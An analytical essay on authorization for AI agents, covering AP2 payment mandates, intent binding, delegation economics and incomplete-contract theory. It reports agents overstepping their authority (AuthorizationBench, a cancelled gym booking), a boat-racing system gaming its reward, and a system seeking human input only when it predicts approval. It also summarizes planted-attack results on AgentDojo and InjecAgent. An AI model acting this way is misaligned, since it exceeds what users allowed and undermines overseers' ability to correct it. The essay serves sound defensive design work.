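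How an agent reaches a goal can matter as much as the goal. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records itself or send them to an outside service. The report may be equally good either way, but using the service discloses the records to another company, and permission to write the report does not settle whether that disclosure is acceptable.

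Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, comes closer to expressing a purpose. A request can include structured details that limit the permission to, for example, one payment of $120 to a named shop, rather than allowing payments in general. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that such a grant still doesn't restrict which permitted operations the agent combines, or take account of what it has already done. It also works best when the user already knows the shop and the price, and a user who sends an agent to find a pair of shoes doesn't know either.

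### How a payment mandate works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, lets the user sign a record in which some details are still open. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls for two such records, a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. If the user is there to approve the finished basket, the mandates simply record what she approved. If she is away, the process has five steps:

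1. The shopping agent works out what she wants and drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, which set the terms of a future purchase.
2. She reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved.
3. The agent finds a product, and the merchant signs the contents of the basket.
4. The agent enters the details in two closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
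5. The merchant checks the basket against the terms she signed, and her credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment.

A digital signature shows who approved a record and whether anyone has altered it since. The closed mandates also contain a hash, a short fingerprint of the basket, so the agent cannot use approval for one basket to pay for another. AP2 treats an agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker and leaves all the checking to ordinary code.

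### One pair of running shoes

Suppose a runner tells her agent to buy "one pair of running shoes, at most $120, by Friday". AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two kinds of limit, one on merchants and one on products and their quantities. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight, including limits on the amount, the payee, the card or account, the payment date and repeated use. With these, her request becomes:

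| Her words | What the mandates can record | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | A quantity of one | Whether she has bought a pair herself in the meantime |
| Running shoes | A list of acceptable product codes | Whether the shoes suit her |
| At most $120 | A maximum payment of 12,000 cents | Whether the same pair costs less elsewhere |
| By Friday | A latest date for the payment | When the shoes arrive |

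She needs the shoes for a race on Saturday, and she signs mandates that list three models in her size and two shops. The agent could then make any of these purchases:

- On Thursday, it pays $110 for a listed pair that will arrive the following Wednesday.
- It pays $95 for a listed pair in a clearance sale that allows no returns, although she has never worn that model.
- It pays $119 for a listed pair that the other shop sells for $75.

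Each purchase satisfies both mandates, but she would have refused all of them if the agent had asked. The first passes because the date limit applies to the payment, and AP2 has no standard limit on delivery. It has none on return terms either. The third passes because the merchant and the credential provider check the price against her maximum, not against other shops' prices.

AP2's documentation contains a similar example, a $199 gold sneaker. The open mandates specify the product and the shop and set a maximum of $200. The merchant's signed basket includes standard shipping and 30-day returns, but a basket with no right to return the shoes would have passed the same checks.

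The mandates also block purchases she would welcome, such as a listed pair at $121 or the right shoes from a third shop. Even a basket with free socks added as a separate item fails the check, because the merchant's software has to match every item in the basket with an item in the mandate, with nothing left over.

AP2's first version, v0.1, could record more of what the user wanted. Its "Intent Mandate" could include a product category and criteria such as whether the purchase was refundable. It also had a "Prompt Playback" field, in which the agent wrote its understanding of the request in ordinary language. Ordinary code cannot check a purchase against that kind of description. The standard limits in v0.2 cover less of what the user wanted, but a merchant's software can check all of them.

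Developers can add new kinds of limit to v0.2 if they also supply an exact method of checking them. A limit on the delivery date would prevent the first of the runner's bad purchases if merchants put a reliable date in the basket they sign.

An error in the first of the five steps is harder to fix. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. If the runner's agent lists three models of trail shoe and she runs on roads, the signed mandate will contain that mistake. She can notice it on the trusted surface, but only if she reads the product names and knows what they mean. Many people who ask an agent to choose their shoes do so because they would rather not study the options.

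### Repeated purchases and trading

The runner's mandates are for a single purchase. To stop an agent from buying twice, AP2 forbids it from creating overlapping mandates until it receives notice that the first attempt has failed. This relies on the agent, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker, so it would be safer if the credential provider also kept count.

For repeated purchases, a payment mandate can set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. The budget is an aggregate limit, which the office purchasing agent lacked. To enforce it, the software that checks the mandate has to record every payment, which a cap on individual payments does not require.

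The total an agent may spend can also grow without anyone raising a limit. Suppose a user lets an agent spend $200 at each of three shops, for a total of $600. If she adds a fourth shop, the agent can spend $800, even though the limit for each shop is still $200. Dakota, a payments company, says in its developer documentation that it allows a new payee only if the mandate also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Removing a payee is always allowed, since it can only reduce what the agent may spend.

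Such ceilings are still not common enough to rely on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified two main gaps: enforcing permissions at the moment an agent acts, and limiting the combined effect of its permitted actions.

AP2 is designed for shopping, and its budget would work poorly for a trading agent because it adds up payments without subtracting sales. Suppose a user gives an agent $500 to trade with and expects it to buy and sell 20 times in a month. The agent needs a $10,000 budget to make 20 purchases of $500. But if the account held enough money, the agent could use that budget to buy $10,000 of shares without selling any, even with a $500 cap on each purchase.

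The user wants to limit the agent's position, which is the value of what it holds at any one time. Knight Capital set such a limit for its holding account but did not enforce it.

A payment mandate also does not cover what a trading agent gives away. If the agent sells $5,000 of shares for $50, or sends cryptocurrency to a stranger, it has not bought anything, so the transaction doesn't count against a spending cap. A trading mandate would also need a minimum selling price and a list of permitted recipients. However, a minimum price may stop the agent from selling in a crash, when the user most wants to get out. In the 2010 sell programme, by contrast, the fund's algorithm kept selling regardless of price.

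### Intent binding

*Bounded Agents* extends the idea of a mandate from payments to everything an agent does in a session. The agent starts with a scope, S, which lists the resources and types of action it may use. Whoever starts the session then declares the task. The declaration, Ψ, contains a sentence stating the objective, patterns describing the permitted resources, and the permitted types of action. It can also list resources that are forbidden even if other entries allow them. In intent binding, software outside the model checks each proposed action against both S and Ψ. The agent cannot change either of them.

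When the session starts, the software requires every resource and type of action in the declaration to be in the scope too. The scope therefore already permits any action that the declaration permits, so the declaration can only narrow the agent's permissions.

For example, an agent's scope might let it read, write and delete files in three folders. If the declared task permits only reading and writing in one of them, the agent can no longer delete anything or open the other two. No declaration could give it access to a fourth folder. This helps protect against an attacker who hides instructions in a document, because the agent cannot gain permissions from anything it reads.

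But the proof only compares two written lists. It would be just as valid if the user wanted running shoes and the declared task was to buy frying pans, since it does not include the set of actions she would accept. The stated objective does not help, because the formal check uses only the resources and the types of action. Muruaga acknowledges this limit and does not claim that the system can determine whether a permitted action is the right one.

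There is also an exception to "never widen". The system can ban combinations of actions that are harmless separately, such as reading confidential files and then sending messages outside the company. But a ban on a pair of actions is lifted if the declared task explicitly authorises both types. A user who wants to send one contract to a client may therefore also let the agent send out other confidential files that the declaration covers. The declaration widens the set of permitted sequences, even though it adds no resource or type of action. Bans on sequences of three or more actions have no such exception.

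Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga simulated an attacker who had taken over the model by inserting a harmful action after the agent's first legitimate one. Without protection, attacks that deleted something succeeded 38.6% of the time, and attacks that created or changed something, such as a calendar entry, succeeded 90.5% of the time. When the system enforced the declared task, the rates fell to 4.0% and 12.1%.

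Across all types of attack, 18 of 609 attempts still succeeded. Fourteen of these used the same type of action as the task. Twelve of the 14 created a calendar entry the user would not have wanted, which the declaration permitted because the task also involved writing data.

The system does not check the details of an action, such as who receives a payment. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks got through for this reason. AP2 does check such details, so the two approaches could work well together.

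The protection also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 task-attack pairs, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. These results all come from artificial tasks, and mostly from planted attacks, whereas agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped more often under ordinary pressures.

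### Can anyone verify intent?

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, object to any claim that software has "verified" what a user wants. They distinguish whether an action is what the user wanted from whether it follows the rules, such as a $120 limit on the shoes. Software can check that the rules are met before the purchase and confirm it afterwards. But they argue that intent has no formal definition, so there is nothing definite to check an action against. Nobody can observe the user's state of mind afterwards either, and her feedback will depend partly on how the purchase turned out.

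Their example of a misleading label is Verifiable Intent, an open standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. They don't object to its engineering. Signatures protect the amount, the merchant and the time window, and the record includes the user's open-ended instructions without any claim that cryptography enforces them. But they think the name may lead auditors, regulators and users to conclude that the harder problem has been solved. The objection also applies to AP2, since its specification states that a verifier can use the constraints to check that a purchase will "match the User's intent".

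They also argue that a correct refusal can harm the user. In their example, an agent trying to rent a flat for a user pays a holding deposit, which she loses if the application fails. The letting agency's agent then demands her complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this exceeds what she agreed to share and stops the process. This protects her data, but she loses the deposit and doesn't get the flat. A person in the same position could have negotiated with the agency or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

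Bhatia and Neuman want software to report both whether an action passes the rules and an openly uncertain estimate of how well it fits the user's intent. The minimum acceptable estimate should be higher when the action is harder to reverse. Let p be the estimated probability that a purchase is what the user wants, G the gain if it is and L the loss if it isn't. Buying is worthwhile on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, so p must be above L/(G + L).

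Suppose a suitable pair of shoes saves the runner $20 worth of time. If she can return an unsuitable pair for $5 in postage, the estimate, p, needs to be above 5/25, or 20%. If the shop takes no returns and she would lose $120, p needs to be above 120/140, or about 86%. The calculation depends on an accurate p, but Bhatia and Neuman doubt that anyone can calibrate it, because there is no objective record of what users intended.

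They are right that a signature cannot prove that an action matches the user's intent, but they are probably too pessimistic about measuring the match. If intent means the set of actions a user would accept if asked, a researcher can measure it by asking. The runner could accept or reject 100 possible purchases before her agent starts, so that no outcome influences her answers. The researcher could then take the purchases that the software rated 90% likely to suit her and check whether she accepted about 90% of them. Her answers would also show how many purchases she would reject even though they satisfy her mandate. This method would measure how often the software is wrong, but it would not prove that any particular purchase is right, and it would work poorly for people who don't know what they want until they see it.

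The lost deposit is a reason to design refusals better, but it does not show that the monitor should have let the agent continue. Once the agency had the bank history and biometric data, the user could not have taken them back. Bhatia and Neuman don't dispute the refusal. When a loss can't be undone, they want the monitor to show the user the trade-off before it stops the agent, so that she can decide which loss to accept. She may be asleep at the time, but she could choose a default when she signs the mandate.

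The mandate could also forbid the agent from paying a deposit until the agency has listed every document it requires. That would have saved the deposit in this case, but it might lose her a flat she wants, because the flat stays on the market until the agent pays the deposit.

Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching the remedy for reversible losses to the permission itself. An agent that passed on authority to reserve $120 would also pass on an instruction to release the money if the purchase failed. They worry that easy remedies could tempt developers to let agents guess more often, although nobody has measured this effect in such systems. To counter this, they propose keeping a permanent record of each reversal and counting it against the agent that caused it.

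### Who bears the loss

AP2's first version raised the question of whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment network should be responsible for a mistaken purchase. The protocol provides evidence for settling that question but does not assign responsibility. Version 0.2 explains how to check the signed mandates and receipts in a dispute, but leaves the rules for resolving the dispute to others.

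The evidence will often favour the merchant. If the runner complains that her shoes arrived after the race, the shop can produce her signed mandate and show that the sale met every term. The shop may know nothing about the race, because the agent protects her privacy by showing the shop only the terms it needs to check. Under the optional rule in the UN's Model Law, she could get out of the purchase only if the shop knew or should have known that she did not expect it, which is harder to prove when the mandate is valid.

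She may have a better case against the company that supplied the agent, since a reasonable assistant who knew about the race would have checked the delivery date. The most useful evidence for that claim would be a record of what she asked for and how the agent understood it. The "Prompt Playback" field in AP2's first version could have provided that record, even though no merchant's software could have enforced it.

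FINRA makes the same distinction when it warns about agents that exceed their actual or intended authority. A broker could use a signed mandate to show whether a trade was within the agent's actual authority, but would need other evidence, such as the client's instructions and earlier trades, to find out whether it was within the intended authority.

Official work on standards has so far concentrated on actual authority. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST proposed a demonstration project on identifying agents, delegating authority to them and logging what they do, according to Bhatia and Neuman. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in to online services, has begun work on trusted interactions between agents. AP2's developers plan to continue standardising their protocol there. Common standards would make it easier to prove what a user signed, which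 helps when an agent or a merchant is dishonest but not in a case like the runner's, where the agent bought exactly what her mandate allowed.

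## Why longer lists of limits do not close the gap

The runner whose shoes arrived after her race could add a limit to her mandate after every bad purchase, but would probably never get an agent that bought only what she wanted. Economics, contract theory and computer science each offer an argument for this, though all three arguments have exceptions.

### The best cap on a biased agent

Economists who study delegation ask which actions a principal should allow when the agent knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay or fine the agent based on its choice, and can only restrict the options in advance. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) reduces the contract to a set of permitted decisions, which is the same thing as the envelope.

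Much of this work builds on a 1984 model by Bengt Holmström, which Anesi and Seidmann (2011) describe in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. The principal's ideal action, t, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent observes t. The agent's ideal action is t + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and its own ideal.

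Suppose a shop's ordering software decides how many thousand boxes of stock to buy each week. The shop needs t thousand, where t is between 0 and 1, but the developers tuned the software to avoid empty shelves, so it always aims 100 boxes too high, a bias of 0.1. If the owner sets a cap of c, the software orders t + 0.1 or c, whichever is smaller. For caps between 0.1 and 1.1, the owner's expected loss is 0.01(c − 0.1) + [(1 − c)³ + 0.001]/3. The first term covers the weeks when the cap has no effect, and the second covers the weeks when it does. This loss is smallest when (1 − c)² = 0.01, which gives a cap of 0.9.

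| Limit | Weeks with too much stock | Weeks with too little | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100% | 0% | 0.0100 |
| Cap of 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 0.0093 |
| Cap of 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 0.0087 |
| Cap of 0.8 | 80% | 20% | 0.0100 |
| Cap of 0.7 | 70% | 30% | 0.0153 |
| Always order 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.0833 |

Even with the best cap, the software buys 100 boxes too many whenever the shop needs fewer than 800. This cap reduces the expected loss by only about 13%. A cap of 0.8 prevents more over-ordering but leaves the shop short so often that the owner would do equally well with no cap.

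A second limit can make things worse. Suppose the owner also forbids orders between 400 and 600 boxes. If the software would have bought 450, it now buys 400, which is closer to what the shop needs, but if it would have bought 550, it now buys 600, which is further away. Loss grows with the square of the error, so the larger errors outweigh the smaller ones, and the expected loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0093. According to Anesi and Seidmann, Melumad and Shibano proved in 1991 that the best set of permitted actions in this model is a single unbroken range. Alonso and Matouschek found that such a range is also best in more general models if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Otherwise, banning some middle values can help, for example when the agent responds too little to changes in the situation.

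A list can close the gap completely if there are only a few possible situations. Suppose the shop only ever needs 0, 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 boxes, and the owner permits exactly those five orders. When the shop needs 500, the software would order 600 if it could, but 500 is closer to 600 than 750 is, so it orders the right amount. Anesi and Seidmann show that with a bias of 0.1 this works for up to six evenly spaced amounts. With seven, the next amount up is close enough that the software orders it instead. The method therefore suits a machine with a few settings much better than an agent shopping on the open web.

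A more basic objection is that software has no interests of its own, so the model of a biased agent may not apply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, reply that an AI system pursues the goal its designer wrote down, which may differ from the one the designer had in mind. When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle through the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The difference between the two goals works like a bias. This is a good answer for systems that optimise something, but it fits the 2010 sell programme less well, since that programme had no goal beyond its settings.

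### What a contract leaves out

The menu of five orders works because the owner knows every situation in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that principals usually don't, drawing on the theory of incomplete contracts. The theory starts from the fact that what a principal wants depends on circumstances. People fail to imagine some of these, and leave out others because covering them did not seem worthwhile. They also leave out terms that depend on facts a court could not verify. Suppose a contract calls for delivery of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the contract states neither exception.

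Combinations of circumstances make limits harder to draft. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a purchase, such as whether the buyer already owns the item, can combine in more than a million ways. Most combinations need no special treatment, but whoever drafts the limits has to find the ones that do.

People manage with short contracts because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier AI safety research in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and a vase later appears in its path. If the robot's reward depends only on moving boxes, it ignores the vase and may knock it over. A person whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it because she knows her employer could charge her for the damage and others would think badly of her.

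The robot's owner could add a rule against breaking vases, but the right action still depends on the circumstances, so the rule needs exceptions, and each exception can need exceptions of its own. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, saving the vase hardly matters. But if the vase is sacred to those people, they may believe that breaking it will harm their recovery.

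An extra term can also have side effects. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Holmström and Milgrom on employees with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to spend time on test practice rather than creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Holmström and Milgrom were writing about rewards, but limits can have a similar effect. If the runner insists on delivery by Friday, her agent may meet the date by choosing a shop that takes no returns.

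Better judgement by the agent probably narrows the gap more than extra terms would, but it has not closed it. An agent that fills in what its instructions leave out, as a sensible person would, doesn't need a complete list, and this objection to the argument is much stronger than it was in 2018. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI that could learn a community's norms and predict which actions people would condemn. Language models can now do a fair amount of this, and most would probably advise the robot to go round the vase. But predicting disapproval is different from acting on the prediction, which they treat as a further design problem. The agents in AuthorizationBench were built on such models and still overstepped in about a fifth of runs, though the tests put pressure on them.

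### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how much a written rule can settle by itself. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is less clear. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart used the example to argue that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra of uncertainty".

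Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule may not have meant to exclude it. Fuller thought people interpreting a law should look for the purpose of the whole provision, not the meaning of individual words.

Software hides this uncertainty because a program that enforces the park rule has to give some answer about roller skates. Its developer chooses one, perhaps without noticing the choice. A list of 50 kinds of vehicle would settle more of Hart's doubtful cases. It would not help with Fuller's truck, because the list would rightly include trucks and this one may still belong in the park.

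Instead of a rule, the park could have a standard, such as "nothing that endangers or disturbs visitors". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. The amount of detail is a separate question, as *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) also explains. This helps to explain why longer lists of limits do not close the gap. Adding a limit adds detail, but whoever writes it still has to do so before the agent acts, without the facts that emerge later.

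A standard can take account of those facts, but somebody has to apply it each time. Suppose a company spends $2,000 writing and testing a purchasing rule, and the rule's mistakes cost an average of $1 per purchase. Suppose also that a person can judge each purchase against a standard for $5 and makes no mistakes. The rule becomes cheaper after 500 purchases, which a busy automated system might make in a day. But if the rule's mistakes cost $6 per purchase, the standard is cheaper at any volume.

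A standard also makes it harder to know in advance what is allowed, and a court applies it only after the loss. The Quoine dispute took nearly three years to decide, and the judges still disagreed. A reviewer who applies the standard before each action avoids this delay, but has less information than a court and must keep up with the system.

### Optimising for part of what somebody wants

The ordering software's target was always just 100 boxes too high. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead studies a system that pursues an incomplete goal as far as it can. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and the principal wants more of each. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The principal gives the system a goal that mentions only J of the attributes, where J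 is less than L.

The system gains nothing from attributes its goal doesn't mention, and lowering them frees resources for the rest. If the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then prove a stronger result for cases where any sufficiently large change to the world is impossible or undesirable. In these cases, the system eventually drives the principal's welfare down to any given level, however low, if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This can happen when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it uses.

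A small example shows how little a longer list may help. Let an attribute at level s contribute −e^(−s) to the principal's welfare, so that shortages hurt far more than surpluses help. All attributes start at 0, and their sum cannot exceed 0. If the goal omits one attribute, the system lowers it to its floor and divides the gain equally among the others. The principal's welfare then changes as follows:

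| Floor of the omitted attribute | Goal lists 3 of 4 | Goal lists 9 of 10 | Goal lists 99 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| −3 | −17.2 | −16.5 | −16.1 |
| −5 | −145.0 | −143.6 | −142.5 |

A goal that lists 99 of 100 attributes does almost as much damage as one that lists 3 of 4. The damage depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. If it can't fall far, the omission may do little harm, and disaster is no longer guaranteed. For example, if nobody mentions a delivery date, the runner could miss a race, but she can't be ruined by the omission.

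The result also assumes that the system pursues one fixed goal without stopping. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the owners of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but the system's goal covers only revenue and engagement. Overall welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls, so a system that stopped early enough would have helped. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their work among studies that discuss reducing the risk from a badly specified goal by limiting how strongly a system optimises.

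Another reason to apply the theorem cautiously here is that it concerns goals, whereas a limit only rules out actions. An agent with a $500 cap isn't necessarily trying to spend $500. The theorem becomes relevant when something else pushes the agent towards an extreme, such as an instruction to find the lowest possible price.

One remedy is to make the system keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level, so that any progress towards a suitably chosen goal is a real gain for the principal. But the designer would have to protect attributes that nobody has identified.

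Another remedy is repeated correction. At regular intervals, the principal checks the state of the world and keeps the goal, changes it or switches the system off. If the system could do unlimited damage between checks, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system wastes nothing and lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise a listed one. They also have the principal list the attributes whose improvement is worth the most for the resources used. Welfare then rises for a while, but the principal has to update the goal before the world has changed too much.

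How often the principal must check depends on the system's speed. Citigroup's algorithm sold about $100 million of shares a minute, so limiting mistaken sales to $50 million would have required a check every 30 seconds. The system must also leave the principal able to intervene. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that how readily a system seeks human input could be a sign that its goal matches the principal's, since it would then lose less by being corrected. They warn that the number of requests alone would be a poor measure, because a badly aligned system could request input only when it predicted approval.

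Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining both remedies lets the system approach the best possible state with a goal that mentions only two attributes at a time, provided the principal keeps changing which two. In theory, repeatedly revising a very short list can therefore work better than writing a long one and leaving it fixed. But the principal still has to compare all the attributes at every check to choose the right two, and so must keep deciding what matters throughout the job instead of only at the start.

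### When one total is enough

The theory also gives a good reason to set hard limits. If the office purchasing agent can spend at most $2,000 a month, its purchases can't cost the company more than that, whatever the manager intended. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the cap sets a high minimum for the company's bank balance.

An aggregate limit can also improve the agent's choices. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that suitable caps bring a principal close to the ideal outcome when there are many independent decisions. In the simplest case, the cap is a ceiling on the weighted average of the agent's actions. Suppose the ordering software now buys 100 products, each with its own need between 0 and 1 and the same bias of 0.1. If the owner caps the average order at 0.5, the software can no longer over-order everything, so it reduces all its orders by the same amount.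 The expected loss per product is about 0.0008, less than a tenth of the 0.0087 under the best separate caps. The owner doesn't need to know the need for any one product, because the average need will almost always be close to 0.5.

Simple limits can also work when the principal doesn't know the agent's bias. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) finds that a budget can give the best protection against the worst type of agent. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* concludes that a principal who dislikes large errors strongly enough should set the same cap for every agent.

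The calculation for 100 products depends on their needs being independent. If a cold winter raises the average need to 0.7, the same cap leaves the shop about 0.2 short on every product. The loss per product is then 0.04, four times the loss with no cap. The owner could raise the cap for the winter, but only after noticing that it was too low.

A cap on a total also prevents only the harm that the total measures. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking spent nothing, so even a spending cap of zero would have allowed the cancellation. Where money does measure all the harm, a cap limits the size of the gap but does not close it. The office agent could still spend its full $2,000 every month on toner that nobody needs, until someone noticed.
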